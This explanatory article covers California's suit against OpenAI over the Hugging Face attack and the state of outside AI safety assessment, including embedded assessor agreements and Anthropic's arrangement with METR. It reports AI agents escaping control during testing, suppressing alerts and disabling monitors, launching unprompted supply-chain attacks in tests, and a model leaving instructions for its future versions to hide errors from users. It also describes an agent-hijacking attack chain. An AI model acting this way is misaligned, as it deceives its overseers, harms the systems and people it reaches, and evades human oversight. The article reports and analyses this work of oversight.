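California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

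Both of the state's claims rest on general laws much older than the AI industry. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law concerns harm to a whole community. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, along with court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models or to give up profits would matter far more.

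Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents, a number that comes from the complaint. These are cases in which OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents during testing, and nobody has separately confirmed that all 80 were cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports a further allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape while assuring the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight.

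OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to stronger safeguards and to the detailed technical and independent reports that followed the attack, in a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on any of the claims.

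The state uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta also accuses the company of a lack of transparency. Other developers may conclude that publishing less would give prosecutors less to quote. A court could reduce that temptation by imposing smaller penalties on companies that disclose promptly and completely, and a legislature could write such a rule into law.

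In June 2026, the federal government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that cut off customers' access for part of the month, regardless of what the published cards contained. Officials may have good reasons to keep some of their evidence secret. But without a published standard, a developer can't know which tests would satisfy them, and outsiders can't tell whether new evidence or a change of mind ended the restriction. A fairly simple standard might specify which attacks the safeguards have to withstand, who runs the test, and how quickly officials must review the result.

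### Four levels of outside access

An outside assessor can check only what it has access to. In practice, access comes in roughly four levels, and an assessor at a higher level usually has the lower ones too.

| Access | What an assessor can check | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | Whether the product resists attacks, as any customer would meet it | The full chain of thought; abilities that the safeguards block |
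| Pre-release model | The model's abilities and conduct before launch, sometimes with safeguards off | How the developer trained it; how it behaves in the developer's own work |
| Internal logs | What the model did in training, tests and internal use, and whether monitors noticed | Anything that nobody logged; why managers made their decisions |
| Staff | What employees know, suspect or disagree about | Whatever they don't know or don't dare to say |

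OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4. A good example of the second level is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested ChatGPT agent in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped the testers understand how the system fitted together, and they later attacked the released product. They found two unknown security flaws but at first thought the product's other protections made both unusable. Then they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, letting an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. A team that tested only the software or only the model would probably have missed it.

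Giving outside assessors deeper access also brings risks. In an August 2026 notice on outside cyber evaluations, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its testing partners had found incidents where a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. An outside assessor who tests a model with lowered safeguards needs a sandbox and monitoring at least as good as the developer's.

### A British test that seems to contradict OpenAI's

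The UK AI Security Institute had second-level access when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. The test, run in a simulation, gave the model an opportunity for a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker gets into other people's systems by tampering with software they will install. No one had asked the model to attack, and the targets were outside the scope of its task. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

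The order was reversed on OpenAI's honeypot test, where Sol often attacked the planted service and Astra never did. A customer who sees both results might reasonably wonder which to believe.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the two models unless the number of runs was very small. The percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with Astra completing 14 attacks and Sol completing 3, though other numbers would also fit. With 48 runs each, the 95% intervals would be about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol, which barely touch.

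The gap may be partly due to the model version. The institute tested a pre-release checkpoint, which OpenAI may have trained further before release. Running the same test on the released version would settle this.

The institute also tested Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. Customers use Astra with both the classifiers and the monitors on, so their rate of completed attacks should be below 29.2%. But the missing classifiers don't easily explain why the two models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's honeypot test, because OpenAI ran that test with production safeguards off too.

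The scenario is a better explanation. OpenAI counted substantial attacks on a planted service that was easy to break into. The institute counted completed attacks, so a model had to be both willing to attack and able to finish. If Sol had tried in 42% of runs and succeeded in 15% of those attempts, it would have completed an attack in 6.3% of runs. If Astra had tried in only 36.5% of runs but succeeded in 80% of those attempts, it would have completed an attack in 29.2% of runs. These attempt rates are invented to illustrate how a model that attacks less often can still do more damage if it is more skilful.

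Astra may also have learned to avoid the kind of temptation that OpenAI tests for without learning to avoid others. Readers could tell these explanations apart only if the institute published how often each model began an attack as well as how often it finished one. Until then, a company that connects Astra to the system it uses to publish software should give the British result more weight than the honeypot result, because the British scenario is much closer to the company's own risk. The British result is less relevant to an agent that only reads invoices.

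### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations whose staff will work with its internal models and records. The four are Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or undermine the people who oversee them; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that investigates how models behave; Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability; and METR, which had already investigated the Hugging Face attack.

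| Assessor | Question | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developer, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour, approved staff |
| METR | How did the model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and what did the tests and monitors miss? | Not announced | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
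| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw chain of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What do the model's internal workings reveal during training? | Not announced | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happened in internal use, and whether a monitor could have detected the reasoning behind it.

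METR will choose its own priorities within the agreed run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two also have a preliminary agreement for a wider test of OpenAI's monitors, but they haven't settled its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the clearest terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests, and Transluce will publicly report its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Disagreements can go up to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

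### What the assessors may publish

The agreements let OpenAI remove information from the public reports. Under the Transluce agreement, it can ask to redact intellectual property and other non-public material. The Apollo agreement lets OpenAI redact even the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI cannot redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Both assessors may tell readers how the redactions affected their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the agreement.

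The right is useful because readers could otherwise mistake a report based on incomplete records for evidence that nothing went wrong. If, for example, Apollo writes that it found no sabotage in internal use but that OpenAI withheld records for two of the five months it requested, readers can judge how far to trust the finding.

Employees' statements are harder to publish. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo may use information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor had been off for a week in October. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitoring records. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation, and if OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. These terms protect OpenAI from rumours, but they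 also mean the company hears what assessors have learned before the public does. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had already asked for something similar in September, when it published principles that included time to fix problems before assessors published them.

The most damaging restriction is probably the ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face investigation ran on such a model. If Transluce found that a similar model deceived its overseers, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which receives the full report, but not the public. OpenAI has a fair interest in keeping unreleased products secret. It could protect that interest by letting assessors describe the behaviour without naming the model or its abilities.

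### Whether this is employee-level access

Critics say that OpenAI has fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with them.

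Employees matter because they know where to look. An assessor with 10,000 transcripts and no guidance may spend weeks on the wrong ones, while an engineer could point them to the bad week in October within five minutes. thezvi notes that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's work on Hugging Face, ostensibly over how they shared information with an outside partner. Whatever the merits of those dismissals, the remaining staff may now be more cautious with assessors. All three say that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

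Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) raises a different objection, that an investigation isn't independent when the company decides much of what it covers and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The objection is strongest for Goodfire, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but it is more like consulting than auditing.

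thezvi welcomes the agreements as valuable work by credible partners that nobody forced OpenAI to sign. He also points out a gap in what they cover, which is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The annual audits in Illinois could eventually address this.

OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company is giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also links the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its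 safety controls.

The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept the promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. But the assessments can still produce important findings, because assessors can see raw reasoning, internal tests and training transcripts, far more than outsiders could see a year earlier. The restrictions weaken reassuring conclusions most, since OpenAI chooses which records the assessors see. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Nightingale's researchers made a similar point about Apollo in December, saying it might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

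### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic made its pledge first and has come closer to keeping it. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, reports that the researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

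METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture. METR may describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. METR is the only assessor on these terms so far. Anthropic also has two lower tiers of assessor, and those in the lowest tier do a narrow review and need the company's permission to publish.

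An earlier project shows how much the redaction rules matter. From mid-August to late October, before the embedded arrangement, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR interviewed staff and saw sensitive data, including test scores for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

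Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that withholding details makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. The second reason is stronger than most reasons for secrecy, because the information itself would cause the harm. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, so readers have to trust METR's judgement that the hidden evidence supports its conclusions.

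METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with the private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Nobody could have discovered this by testing the public model or reading the published report.

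Anthropic compares its new arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access but not its power. A bank can't ask its inspectors to leave, and its regulator can order it to change its practices. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and if it finds that the company has broken its own policy, it can publish the finding but must rely on others to act on it.
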